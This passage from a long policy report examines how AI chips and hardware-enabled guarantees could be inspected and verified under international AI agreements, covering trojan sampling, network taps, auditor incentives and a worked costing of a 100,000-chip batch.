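| Commercial chip analyst | Chips on sale | Independent of the vendor, but clients choose the questions | Clients, courts and journalists |

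If tools become cheap while design files stay secret, state laboratories and commercial analysts would gain most. A state that can shut a vendor out of its market may already be able to get the files, but it mainly lacks staff. The Huawei centre completed about one product evaluation per employee per year, and software that reads code or sorts through false alarms could raise that rate considerably. Analysts such as TechInsights already work without the files, so cheaper imaging and automatic circuit reconstruction would let them analyse larger parts of a chip.

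Universities and independent researchers would gain most if design files became public. The best public study of destructive inspection was possible because one member of the team had designed the chips, and few researchers can arrange that. Small countries would also benefit, because they too have difficulty getting access to designs. Estonia, for example, has engineers who could read Infineon's designs, but it could not have forced the company to open them by threatening to buy identity cards elsewhere.

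Commercial laboratories might lose some business, since confidential access is a large part of what they sell. They would still have the lasers, the trained staff and a signature that regulators accept, but their customers could ask a graduate student to check the work.

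## Could rival states trust the same chip?

If two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Much of that proof would have to come from hardware inside the other's data centres, and each might suspect the other, or the other's chip makers, of tampering with that hardware. The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After talks with President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

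Suppose two rival states agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing, and a small chip beside each AI processor counted its calculations. Each state would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. If the prover's industry made the counting chip, the verifier could reasonably fear that it undercounts. If the verifier's industry made it, the prover could fear that it copies secret models or contains an off switch. Buying the chip from a third country would help only if neither state thought the other could influence the foundry there.

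### A chip that both sides design and watch

To make a chip that both states can trust, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", the add-on processor described earlier. This processor would handle all data going in and out, so it could sign a claim such as "this model took less than X operations to train" without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip. The design would be open source so that both states could audit it.

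The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the AI chip unless its owner installs a firmware update every three months. The chip's owner, a group of states, or anyone in between could have the power to set the rules. A state that accepts enforcement accepts an off switch on its chips, so it would care a great deal about who has a say in the rules. A processor that only reports is less threatening, but it still handles all of the AI chip's data, and a trojan in it could leak some of that data.

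A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses where a trusted design might come from. Adapting an open root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra would be quickest, but a state might suspect the designers of hiding a subtle weakness. If the two states designed a new processor together, each would have to justify its choices to the other, which would leave little room for unexplained constants. Aarne and Petrie consider the processor's logic the easier part, because experts can check it afterwards, including by formal proof. They expect the enclosure to need closer collaboration, because physical defences are hard to prove secure.

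States that cannot work together could each supply a processor for the same device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a false report would require matching trojans in the two chips. Other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors might raise the overhead from 5% of the AI chip's cost to 10%. However, either bloc could disable the other's chips by hiding a trojan that makes its own processor give a wrong answer. Both would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

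Even a sound design needs people to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest the following:

1. Equipment in the factory makes only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorises a change.
2. Staff from each major bloc stay on site, and cameras record production.
3. Finished processors go to randomly assigned testing facilities, which someone other than the manufacturer runs.
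4. Inspectors test a random sample of the complete devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more thoroughly, and photograph the circuits of some of them in detail.
5. Each buyer receives a random selection of devices, and security researchers can obtain randomly chosen ones to attack.

The international body would publish these procedures and reward teams, including intelligence agencies, that found a way around them.

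If inspectors sample one device in 1,000 and an attacker has altered 1,000, the chance that at least one altered device is in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

If 100 devices were altered, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10%. The chance would also be about 10% with 1,000 altered devices if only a microscope could reveal the trojan and inspectors photographed one in ten of the sampled devices.

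The sample therefore works much better against secretly training a large model, which requires many altered devices, than against stealing a powerful one. Aarne and Petrie note that smuggling out a copy might take only one altered device. Random allocation offers little protection against this kind of theft. If a state's own laboratories receive a fifth of all devices at random, and its agents have altered ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one altered device reaches those laboratories.

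Cheaper inspection would let the international body take a larger sample. If it inspected one device in 100, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered devices, the same chance it previously had with 1,000. But inspecting at that rate would destroy 10,000 AI chips for every million devices made, worth $300 million at $30,000 each. Inspecting the guarantee processors before anyone installs them would spare the AI chips, but would miss a swap made afterwards. Cheaper inspection would also make it easier for each state to run its own laboratory and draw its own sample, so that neither had to trust the other's photographs.

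### Doing without a shared chip

The opposite approach is to assume that rival states will never trust the same processor. Cankaya takes this approach in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. The draft urges researchers to put much less effort into building a processor that both sides would trust. Under its rules, a state trusts a chip that processes information only if the state made and assembled it at home. Inspection by the state's own experts is not enough. The only parts that both sides have to trust contain no logic.

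The most important of these is a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre and sends a copy down a second fibre. The system builds on the network taps described earlier and would work roughly like this:

1. Splitters on the fibres leaving a group of AI servers send a copy of the traffic to taps that the verifier made.
2. The taps turn the traffic into signed hashes. They have one fixed function, so nobody can reprogram them.
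3. The hashes leave through a gateway that the prover made. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light, and it can change the timing too.
4. More splitters let each side check the other's device. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that the taps sent nothing else, and the verifier confirms that the gateway did not alter them.
5. The prover keeps the underlying data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover loads the matching data into an isolated computer system inside its own data centre.
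6. Computers from both sides examine the data there and compare their results. Only an answer in a format agreed beforehand leaves the building.

Checking an AI calculation often means repeating it, which takes a powerful chip that at least one side may distrust. The design therefore gives that chip the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed. A much simpler device, which the verifier trusts, compares the chip's answer with the prover's. Because the chip never receives the prover's answer, it could not fake a match, though it could still get the calculation wrong.

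If a verifier audits 3,000 randomly chosen calculations and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all the calculations broke the rules, regardless of how many there were. But 0.1% can still be a large number. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be about 17 million requests a day.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it adds less than 10% to the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a $30,000 chip, that means less than $3,000, and ideally less than $300. These figures are targets, not estimates, because no one has built the complete system. Its main advantage is that engineers could in principle deploy it quickly, by building it from existing components and adding it to data centres already in use. The aim is to do this within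 weeks or months.

The design still requires each state to trust its own chips. Cankaya acknowledges that making a processor secure enough for one country's national security agencies takes years. A country without a foundry would have to rely on an ally's devices. The prover might smuggle data past the splitters by radio or through the power lines, so the data centre needs guards, sensors and filters. When a hash fails to match, the cause could be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray. The two states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, or one could dismiss every violation as a malfunction.

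Cheaper chip inspection would change this approach the least, because splitters are already simple to inspect. It would mostly help each state check its own taps. If inspection became good enough to rule out trojans in a small foreign chip, Cankaya's rule against trusting such chips would be unnecessarily strict, and countries without foundries could take part more easily.

### Combining checks that fail in different ways

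A third approach avoids depending on any one device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the US think tank RAND, sets out six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others.

| Layer | What might expose cheating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips computed | The verifier may not trust the chips' makers |
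| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The most revealing taps need redesigned equipment |
| Analog sensors | Power use that doesn't fit the declared work | Measurements from outside are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

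The last three layers rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. A whistleblower programme could show employees some of their employer's declarations and have them meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it hard for a government to silence them. Questions would stay within an agreed scope to protect other secrets. States could start this with little preparation, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

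Combining layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If one trojan can defeat all three, that chance stays at 50%. The first three layers partly share a weakness, since each relies on trusted chips to collect or analyse the evidence. An employee's report doesn't depend on any chip, so adding a whistleblower programme to a network tap may be worth more than adding a second kind of sensor.

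The network taps could also produce more data than a prover can store. Connections between AI servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. A prover using Cankaya's system would therefore have to tap quieter connections, record only random samples or be able to recreate the traffic exactly.

### Can inspectors check a rival's design in time?

Baker and colleagues go further than the other proposals into what happens when the verifier distrusts the chip's designer as well as its manufacturer. Besides comparing the silicon with the design and searching the design for backdoors, inspectors then face some less obvious problems:

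- The designer normally holds the key that approves new firmware, so it could approve a malicious version later. The states would have to revoke that key and agree on who gets a new one.
- The designer normally supplies the hashes of approved firmware. The two states could instead calculate them together by simulating a start-up that follows the rules.
- The designer could understate the chip's speed. The prover could then declare all of the work that the chip is supposedly capable of and do more in secret. Inspectors could measure the chip against others they know, or work out its speed from its circuits.

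Another way to check that the layout file matches the code is to repeat the designer's steps from one to the other. But the design software may produce a different layout each time, and running it for a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the original code among the unsolved research problems.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly, because a violation discovered years later might no longer matter. A modern chip can have as many as 100 layers, and removing and photographing them one by one is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that, with 100 copies of a chip, each team could expose a different layer. Microscopes with many electron beams could photograph several parts of each layer at once. Inspectors could also examine only the security block.

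The last suggestion makes the biggest difference. Photographing all 100 layers of a large AI chip would take three million microscope hours, based on the earlier estimate of 30,000 hours per layer, so finishing within a week would require about 18,000 microscopes. For a security block of one square millimetre, 100 microscopes could photograph all 100 layers in a day and a half, plus the time to prepare the samples. The upper layers should go faster because their wiring is coarser, but the finer features of a current AI chip would take longer.

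States therefore can't realistically inspect a whole AI chip in time without much faster microscopes, but a wealthy state could already inspect a small guarantee processor or network tap. This is a good reason to put the verification functions in a separate chip. Faster imaging would help most with the security features built into AI chips, which Baker and colleagues otherwise consider the hardest layer to trust.

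### Thirty years of trying with nuclear warheads

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since around 1990. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead can measure its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. An "information barrier" is a device that takes the measurements and shows only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to pass a fake.

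Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after three decades nobody had produced a device that satisfied both sides. Most projects aimed for simplicity, but one American system ran Windows XP and others used programmable chips with proprietary firmware. No one could show that all these electronics were free of hidden switches.

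Britain and Norway designed a device together, much as Aarne and Petrie now suggest for AI. Each country built a copy of the agreed design, which showed a green light if it detected the right material and a red one if it did not (Hoibraten 2011). But the two countries were friendly, and they used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. Even allies can find the process difficult. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that in a US-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the team playing the inspectors did not expect to have to justify its checks on the equipment, which led to friction.

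Kütt and Glaser's solution was an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed and copied its whole circuit. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Kütt as saying that scientists can "literally check every transistor in the circuit". The processor's age also helps, because its designers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection 40 years later. The device clearly distinguished 150 readings of one radioactive source from 150 readings of a slightly different one, taking two or three minutes per measurement. Glaser later proposed storing the secret reference measurements on punched cards.

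This approach cannot simply carry over to AI. The Apple can record at most about 20,000 one-byte readings a second, while a connection between AI servers may carry 100 billion bytes a second. Caliptra, which might be the basis for a guarantee processor, has about 1,500 times as many transistors as the 6502. It is also a recent design, so its age is no reason to trust it.

The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence that rivals will not soon trust a shared processor. It supports Cankaya's decision to share only parts without logic. It also suggests that an agreement may not need such a processor, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals largely by counting missiles and bombers, which satellites and inspectors could see. States could likewise start with AI limits that are easier to check, such as a cap on the number of chips in a data centre.

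A shared chip may still be possible. No treaty has required states to authenticate warheads with an information barrier, so governments have had little reason to finish one. Researchers in the 1990s also lacked today's tools. Caliptra's logic would cover about one square millimetre at the density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues inspected, and a single microscope could photograph that area at the transistor level in a day and a half. Earlier projects failed because of doubts about hidden switches. If two rival laboratories could each photograph the chip cheaply and prove properties of the published design, they could resolve much of that doubt, though they would still need an enclosure they both trusted.

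### The most useful tools are the least ready

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Ansari also judged how well each would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty with many members, and voluntary action by industry.

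The mechanisms that treaties most need are generally the least mature. Counting calculations on the chip, proving how someone trained a model, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees all still need research and development. Requiring several states to approve a training run is speculative. But inspectors can already visit data centres and measure their power use, and both methods suit a treaty well.

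Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of published work. Secret projects may be further ahead, and the 20 mechanisms rated do not include Cankaya's combination of splitters and taps. But Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of their proposal may have to compromise on security. Little money has gone into the problem so far. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware mechanisms in 2025.

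Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Development would take 18 months to four years, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish in 2032 at the earliest. In Ansari's pessimistic case, chip manufacturing will have spread so widely by 2032 that a few governments can no longer insist on new features. This leverage is already limited between the United States and China, because China makes some of its own AI chips and would have to agree to change them.

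Cheaper proofs and inspections could shorten the development stage, but data centres would not replace their chips any sooner. This is a reason to start with inspectors, whistleblowers and add-on devices while work on a shared chip continues.

Ansari also argues that treaty hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A state with an advanced laboratory could probably break into a few chips, but breaking into thousands would be very expensive. Ansari considers the most serious threat to be a backdoor that a state inserts during design or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run has it. Sampling catches this kind of attack most easily, so cheaper inspection would help most against it.

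Cankaya makes a related point about deterrence. A state that wants to cheat without getting caught should decide against it if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting a violation, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain from cheating to deter it. If the chance rises to 50%, the penalty only has to be more than twice the gain. Better detection matters between large powers because neither can easily impose a severe penalty on the other.

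### Chips that nobody declares

All of these devices monitor only the chips that a state has declared. A state with a million declared chips and another 50,000 in a secret data centre would have 5% more computing power than it reported, even if every declared chip reported accurately. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act would not help if the owner kept the secret chips from replying. Cankaya's design leaves the detection of undeclared chips to other methods.

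Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, with random visits to check it. Factories are the easiest place to start. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen could make chips finer than 14 nm in 2023, and inspectors could compare those factories' output with the number of chips that states declare. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them.

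The hardest chips to account for are those already sold. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records. They think it could cover most of these chips because a few large companies own the vast majority, but they accept that it would miss some, particularly if a government told companies to falsify their records. Replacing existing chips with more secure ones would avoid part of this problem, but Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s alone would cost $120 billion. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to look for secret data centres, as they have looked for secret nuclear sites.

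Undeclared chips also limit how much accuracy is worth paying for. If several percent of a country's chips might be hidden, reducing the error on the declared ones from 1% to 0.1% would add little assurance. The money would probably do more good if spent on counting the chips that leave the factories.

Cheaper microscopes could help identify which foundry made the chips in a hidden data centre, as TechInsights did for a Huawei processor, but someone would first have to find the data centre by other means. If a treaty's inspectors could identify the foundry within days, they could check its production records and ask where the rest of the batch went.

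## How should checkers be chosen, paid and held to account?

Under Common Criteria and S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses and pays the firm that examines its product. The Cambridge researchers who defeated British payment terminals blamed this conflict of interest, but they could not measure how much it distorts reports. The best measurement comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

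Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an auditor the factory hires and pays. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

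Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with the state regulator. It covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the rest, chosen at random, got a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
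4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 7% of the auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke were over the legal limit, compared with 59% when the colleges measured the same factories. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, and the new system cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

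Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

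The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also support one another, since without repeat checks an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They caution that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

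In 2013, the researchers behind a trial of pollution audits in India knew of no audit market where anyone but the audited company hired the auditor. Testing an alternative required a willing regulator. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the trial's funders, the regulator approved the changes and had a place on the study team. A similar trial with chip laboratories would need a certification body or a group of large buyers to take the regulator's role.

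### Would it work for chips?

The conflict of interest is the same, so random assignment and central payment would probably help. An accuracy bonus could backfire, however, because Trojans are presumably so rare that a laboratory could pass every chip without inspecting any, almost always be right, and collect the bonus. That risk was smaller in Gujarat, where more than 40% of readings exceeded the limit, so an auditor who always reported compliance was often wrong.

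One remedy, which Flashbots suggests, is to mix deliberately altered chips into the sample and keep the list of them sealed until the laboratories have reported. If 2% of the chips are altered, a laboratory that passes 200 chips without inspecting them has a 98% chance of passing at least one altered chip. But the manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, and Flashbots warns that this could create new opportunities for attack.

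It would be cheaper and safer to give the laboratory an altered layout file, as Moos did in the first of the microscope studies. This works only if the laboratory cannot get the true file, or a certified photograph of the chip, elsewhere.

There are also few laboratories that can photograph an advanced chip, whereas the Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Choosing randomly among three laboratories offers little protection if the vendor is a major customer of all three. Chip inspectors also need time to learn a complicated design, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in settings like this. Better pay can stop an auditor from slanting reports to win repeat business, but it would do little if the auditor's government has ordered it to stay silent about a trojan.

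### Random draws from factory to buyer

The random draws that Flashbots suggests for chips, inspectors and buyers are part of a longer protocol:

1. The seller enters every chip's public key in a register that anyone can read. Inspectors and buyers register too, and inspectors may have to put down a deposit.
2. A random draw assigns chips to inspectors. If inspecting them all would cost too much, it assigns only a sample.
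3. Inspectors publish signed reports of passes as well as failures.
4. A second inspector, also drawn at random, re-examines any chip that failed and some of those that passed.
5. A final draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

The seller cannot predict which chips an inspector will examine or steer chips to a friendly inspector. An inspector who skips the work risks being contradicted by the next one. Whistleblowers could also put down a deposit to have a particular chip examined, so an employee who knows which chips are bad could direct inspectors to them.

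The protocol depends on every chip having a reliable identity. Industry groups have already defined permanent chip identities and a role for outside authorities in certifying them, but Semiconductor Engineering calls the implementation "spotty, at best". Flashbots doesn't say who would settle a dispute between two inspectors, beyond calling for a governance committee. The protocol also assumes that inspectors can examine a chip after its tamper protection is in place and leave it working. No affordable method can yet do this and also find small trojans.

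### Evidence from a chip that no longer works

Destructive inspection is harder to fit into such a protocol because an opened chip can no longer sign anything to prove its identity. A photograph of a trojan could show a different chip or be faked with image-editing software.

Planted chips make disputes harder to settle. If a laboratory passes a chip on the sealed list, either the laboratory missed the alteration or the manufacturer never made it. If the laboratory fails a chip not on the list, it may have found a real trojan or invented one.

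Flashbots' suggestions include opening chips in public, as some election officials recount votes, and putting a watermark in the silicon that would survive partial destruction. Microscopes could also sign their own images. It would be simpler to have the chip sign a random number on camera, with the vendor's representative present, immediately before the laboratory opens it. The laboratory should then keep what is left of the chip. The Bochum study's method exposes a chip's cells without removing them, so a second laboratory could probably photograph the same specimen.

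The difficulty is smaller if the foundry altered its masks, because anyone who doubts the result can open another chip. It is greatest when an attacker has altered only a few chips, since the chip ruined by the inspection may be the only evidence anyone finds.

### Making dishonesty unprofitable

Suppose that a cheat gains R if nobody notices and loses C if caught, and that the probability of detection is P. On average the cheat makes (1 − P) × R − P × C, so cheating does not pay if

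P × C > (1 − P) × R

This differs slightly from the treaty formula given earlier, because here a cheat who gets caught keeps none of the gain.

Suppose a laboratory can save $50,000 by inventing one inspection result, and a second laboratory repeats 20% of inspections. If a repeat always exposes an invented result, the first laboratory must stand to lose more than $200,000 to deter this. If a repeat exposes only half of invented results, the chance of detection falls to 10% and the loss must exceed $450,000. A deposit could cover either sum. If the first laboratory invents 30 results, the chance that the second repeats none of those inspections is about 0.1%.

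Fines work less well against an intelligence service. A well-placed trojan could be worth billions to it, and the laboratory or foundry it had bribed or coerced would pay the fine. In that case, raising the chance of detection is more useful than raising the fine.

Using several inspectors guards against a dishonest one. If 60% of a large pool are honest, the chance that three random picks include at least one honest inspector is

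1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

With five picks, the chance of including at least one honest inspector rises to 99%. But one honest inspector is enough only if a single adverse report can stop a chip, and that rule gives a dishonest inspector the same power. Three picks from this pool include at least one dishonest inspector 78.4% of the time, and a rival might pay that inspector to block a sound chip. Letting the majority of the three decide would be worse, because honest inspectors would be in the majority only 64.8% of the time. An adverse report should therefore lead to another inspection before anyone bans the chip.

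Inspectors also have to be competent. If an honest inspector has only a 50% chance of seeing the trojan, as with replaced cells in the first 28 nm study, the chance that at least one of three picks reports it drops from 93.6% to 65.7%, or lower if the laboratories tend to miss the same trojans.

The 60% figure is also less stable than the formula implies. If most of the laboratories are in one country, a secret government order could suddenly bring the honest share close to zero. Inspectors could also join the kind of collusion that Rekhi and colleagues studied. The pool should therefore include laboratories from several countries, and the draw should exclude any that do other business with the chip's designer or foundry.

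### Stricter checks for chips that matter more

Few products justify the most thorough checks. A proposal from Ilhan and colleagues, partly from the University of Oxford, would divide assurance into tiers according to how critical a chip is. The strictest checks would go to the products and manufacturing steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third-party authorities would help with verification, and companies would share data in ways that protect their secrets. The checks are meant to work across borders, even between rivals.

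For example, a chip in a desk fan might need no outside inspection. An AI processor might need a design review and an inspection of a sample of its roots of trust. A chip that signs reports under a treaty might need laboratories from rival countries to open a larger sample. Giving each of ten products the $56.7 million audit from the earlier example would cost $567 million. Giving one the full audit and the other nine only the $20 million design review would cost about $237 million.

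Vendors would have an incentive to argue for a low tier, so someone else has to assign it. The product's category doesn't reliably indicate the right tier, as the EU's classes show. The same AI processor may go to a game studio and to the operator of a power grid, and the foundry doesn't know which chip will go where. Whoever assigns the tier would have to base it on the most sensitive expected use and apply it to the whole production run.

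Sharing data without giving away secrets is difficult. Laboratories could jointly train a program to recognise trojans through federated learning, which *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) examines. Each laboratory trains the program on its own photographs and sends the others only the resulting changes to the program's settings. But those changes can sometimes reveal a good deal about the photographs, so a vendor might still object.

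Design files are more sensitive than photographs. In an article from SEMI, a speaker from the chip designer Qualcomm says such files leak through dishonest employees, poorly secured supplier networks and weak controls on subcontractors, among other ways. Giving a laboratory a copy adds to all of these risks. The vendor could instead keep the files in a secure room and have inspectors bring their photographs there. In the Bochum study, comparing a whole chip with its layout file took at most five hours of computing, so the room would not need to be a large facility.

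### Four ways to organise the work

| | Buyers' pool | Laboratories paid from a levy | Public authority | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions the checks | The pool's staff | An independent administrator | A government agency | The body's secretariat |
| Pays | Members, according to how many chips they buy | Vendors, through a charge on every chip | Taxpayers | Member states |
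| Holds the design files | The vendor, which lets reviewers read them on site | The vendor, in a secure room that the administrator supervises | The agency | The vendor, in a room that inspectors from several states can seal |
| Publishes the results | The pool, perhaps to members first | The administrator | The agency, unless it classifies them | The secretariat, if its members allow it |
| Acts on a failure | Members, by refusing delivery or claiming refunds | The market regulator, and buyers through their contracts | The agency, by banning sales | Member states |
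| Who might capture it | Its largest members | The vendors that fund it | The government's spies or its favoured companies | A bloc of states |
| How secrets might leak | Through members that design rival chips | Through laboratory staff | Through the government's own intelligence service | Through inspectors who work for their own government |

**A buyers' pool** is the easiest to start, because it needs no new law. But if the pool publishes its audits, outsiders can read them without paying, and if it keeps them private, small buyers outside the pool can't use them. Several of the cloud firms rich enough to lead a pool also design AI chips, so a vendor would be reluctant to let them see its files.

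**A public authority** has the strongest powers, because it can demand files, seize samples and keep a product off the market. But foreign buyers have the most reason to doubt it, as they might doubt GCHQ or China's evaluation centre. The authority might also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw in a domestic chip.

**An international body** would suit the chips that monitor a treaty. Ansari models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would look for traces of tampering in the silicon and for inconsistencies in a register of chips. For ordinary commercial chips, such a body would probably be too slow, and one powerful member could block an awkward finding.

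**A levy** comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Vendors would still pay, but they could no longer choose the laboratory or withhold its fee. At 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip, or $600, a vendor that sold 10,000 chips would contribute $6 million. That is far less than its audit would cost, and larger vendors would make up the difference. This would help newcomers enter the market but give the largest vendors a good reason to oppose the levy, so it would need either a law or a group of buyers powerful enough to insist on it. The levy's administrator could also become too friendly with the companies that fund it, so people from outside the industry should make up most of its board.

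For commercial AI chips, the levy looks the most workable of the four because it removes the vendor's hold over the laboratory without giving the design files to a government or a competitor.

### A batch of 100,000 chips

Suppose a foundry makes 100,000 AI processors worth $30,000 each, and the administrator has placed them in a tier that requires a design review and a sample of 459 chips. Before manufacture, randomly assigned reviewers read the RTL in the vendor's secure room and check its proofs. The vendor publishes a hash of the layout file so it cannot later substitute another version.

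When the chips are finished, the vendor registers all 100,000 public keys. A public draw selects the sample only after that. The administrator's staff collect the sampled chips from the warehouse, and three laboratories receive 153 each. Every chip signs a random number on camera before a technician opens it.

The laboratories photograph only the root of trust, about one square millimetre. At the rate of the 28 nm study, this takes about 17,000 microscope hours, or 12 days if each laboratory has 20 microscopes. The finer features of a current AI chip would take longer. Inspectors then compare the photographs with the layout file in the secure room. For 23 of the chips, the administrator has altered the file, which exposes any inspector who approves chips without studying the differences. The altered files would not expose a laboratory that reused photographs from one chip for others, so a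 second laboratory photographs 92 of the opened chips again.

The cost, using the same illustrative prices as before, is

$20m + 459 × ($30,000 + $50,000) + 92 × $50,000 = $61.3m

That is $613 per chip, slightly more than the levy raises. Later batches of the same design need no new review and cost $413 per chip, which leaves money for smaller vendors' audits. If the whole process takes three weeks and the vendor pays 5% interest a year, the delay also costs it about $8.6 million on $3 billion of chips. Impatient buyers might prefer to take delivery at once, with a right to return the chips if the inspection fails.

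Now suppose one laboratory reports extra logic in one chip. The administrator pauses deliveries, sends the specimen to the other two laboratories and has them open 20 more chips from the same silicon wafer. If they find the same logic in those chips, the regulator blocks the batch and investigators go to the foundry. If they find it only in the original specimen, someone may have altered a few chips, and the administrator has to draw a much larger sample. If they find nothing, the first laboratory was mistaken or lying. It should lose its deposit only if evidence shows it lied, because otherwise laboratories would learn not to report their doubts.

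If all goes well, a final draw assigns the other 99,541 chips to buyers. The sample would have had a 99% chance of including an altered chip if 1,000 chips were altered, but only a 21% chance if 50 were. At 21%, the penalty would have to be nearly four times the gain to deter the attacker. The final draw partly makes up for this. A buyer of 1,000 chips has about a 40% chance of receiving at least one of the 50 altered chips, and the attacker cannot improve those odds. A cloud company that takes 20,000 chips should expect about ten altered ones, so random delivery protects a small target much better than a large one.

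An attacker could also swap chips after the draw, while another company is assembling the servers. The buyer can have each chip sign a message and look up its key in the register, which would expose a substitute unless the attacker had copied a registered key. Flashbots suggests repeating the inspection every few months on a random sample of chips already in use. If inspection destroys the chips, the levy would have to pay for replacements.
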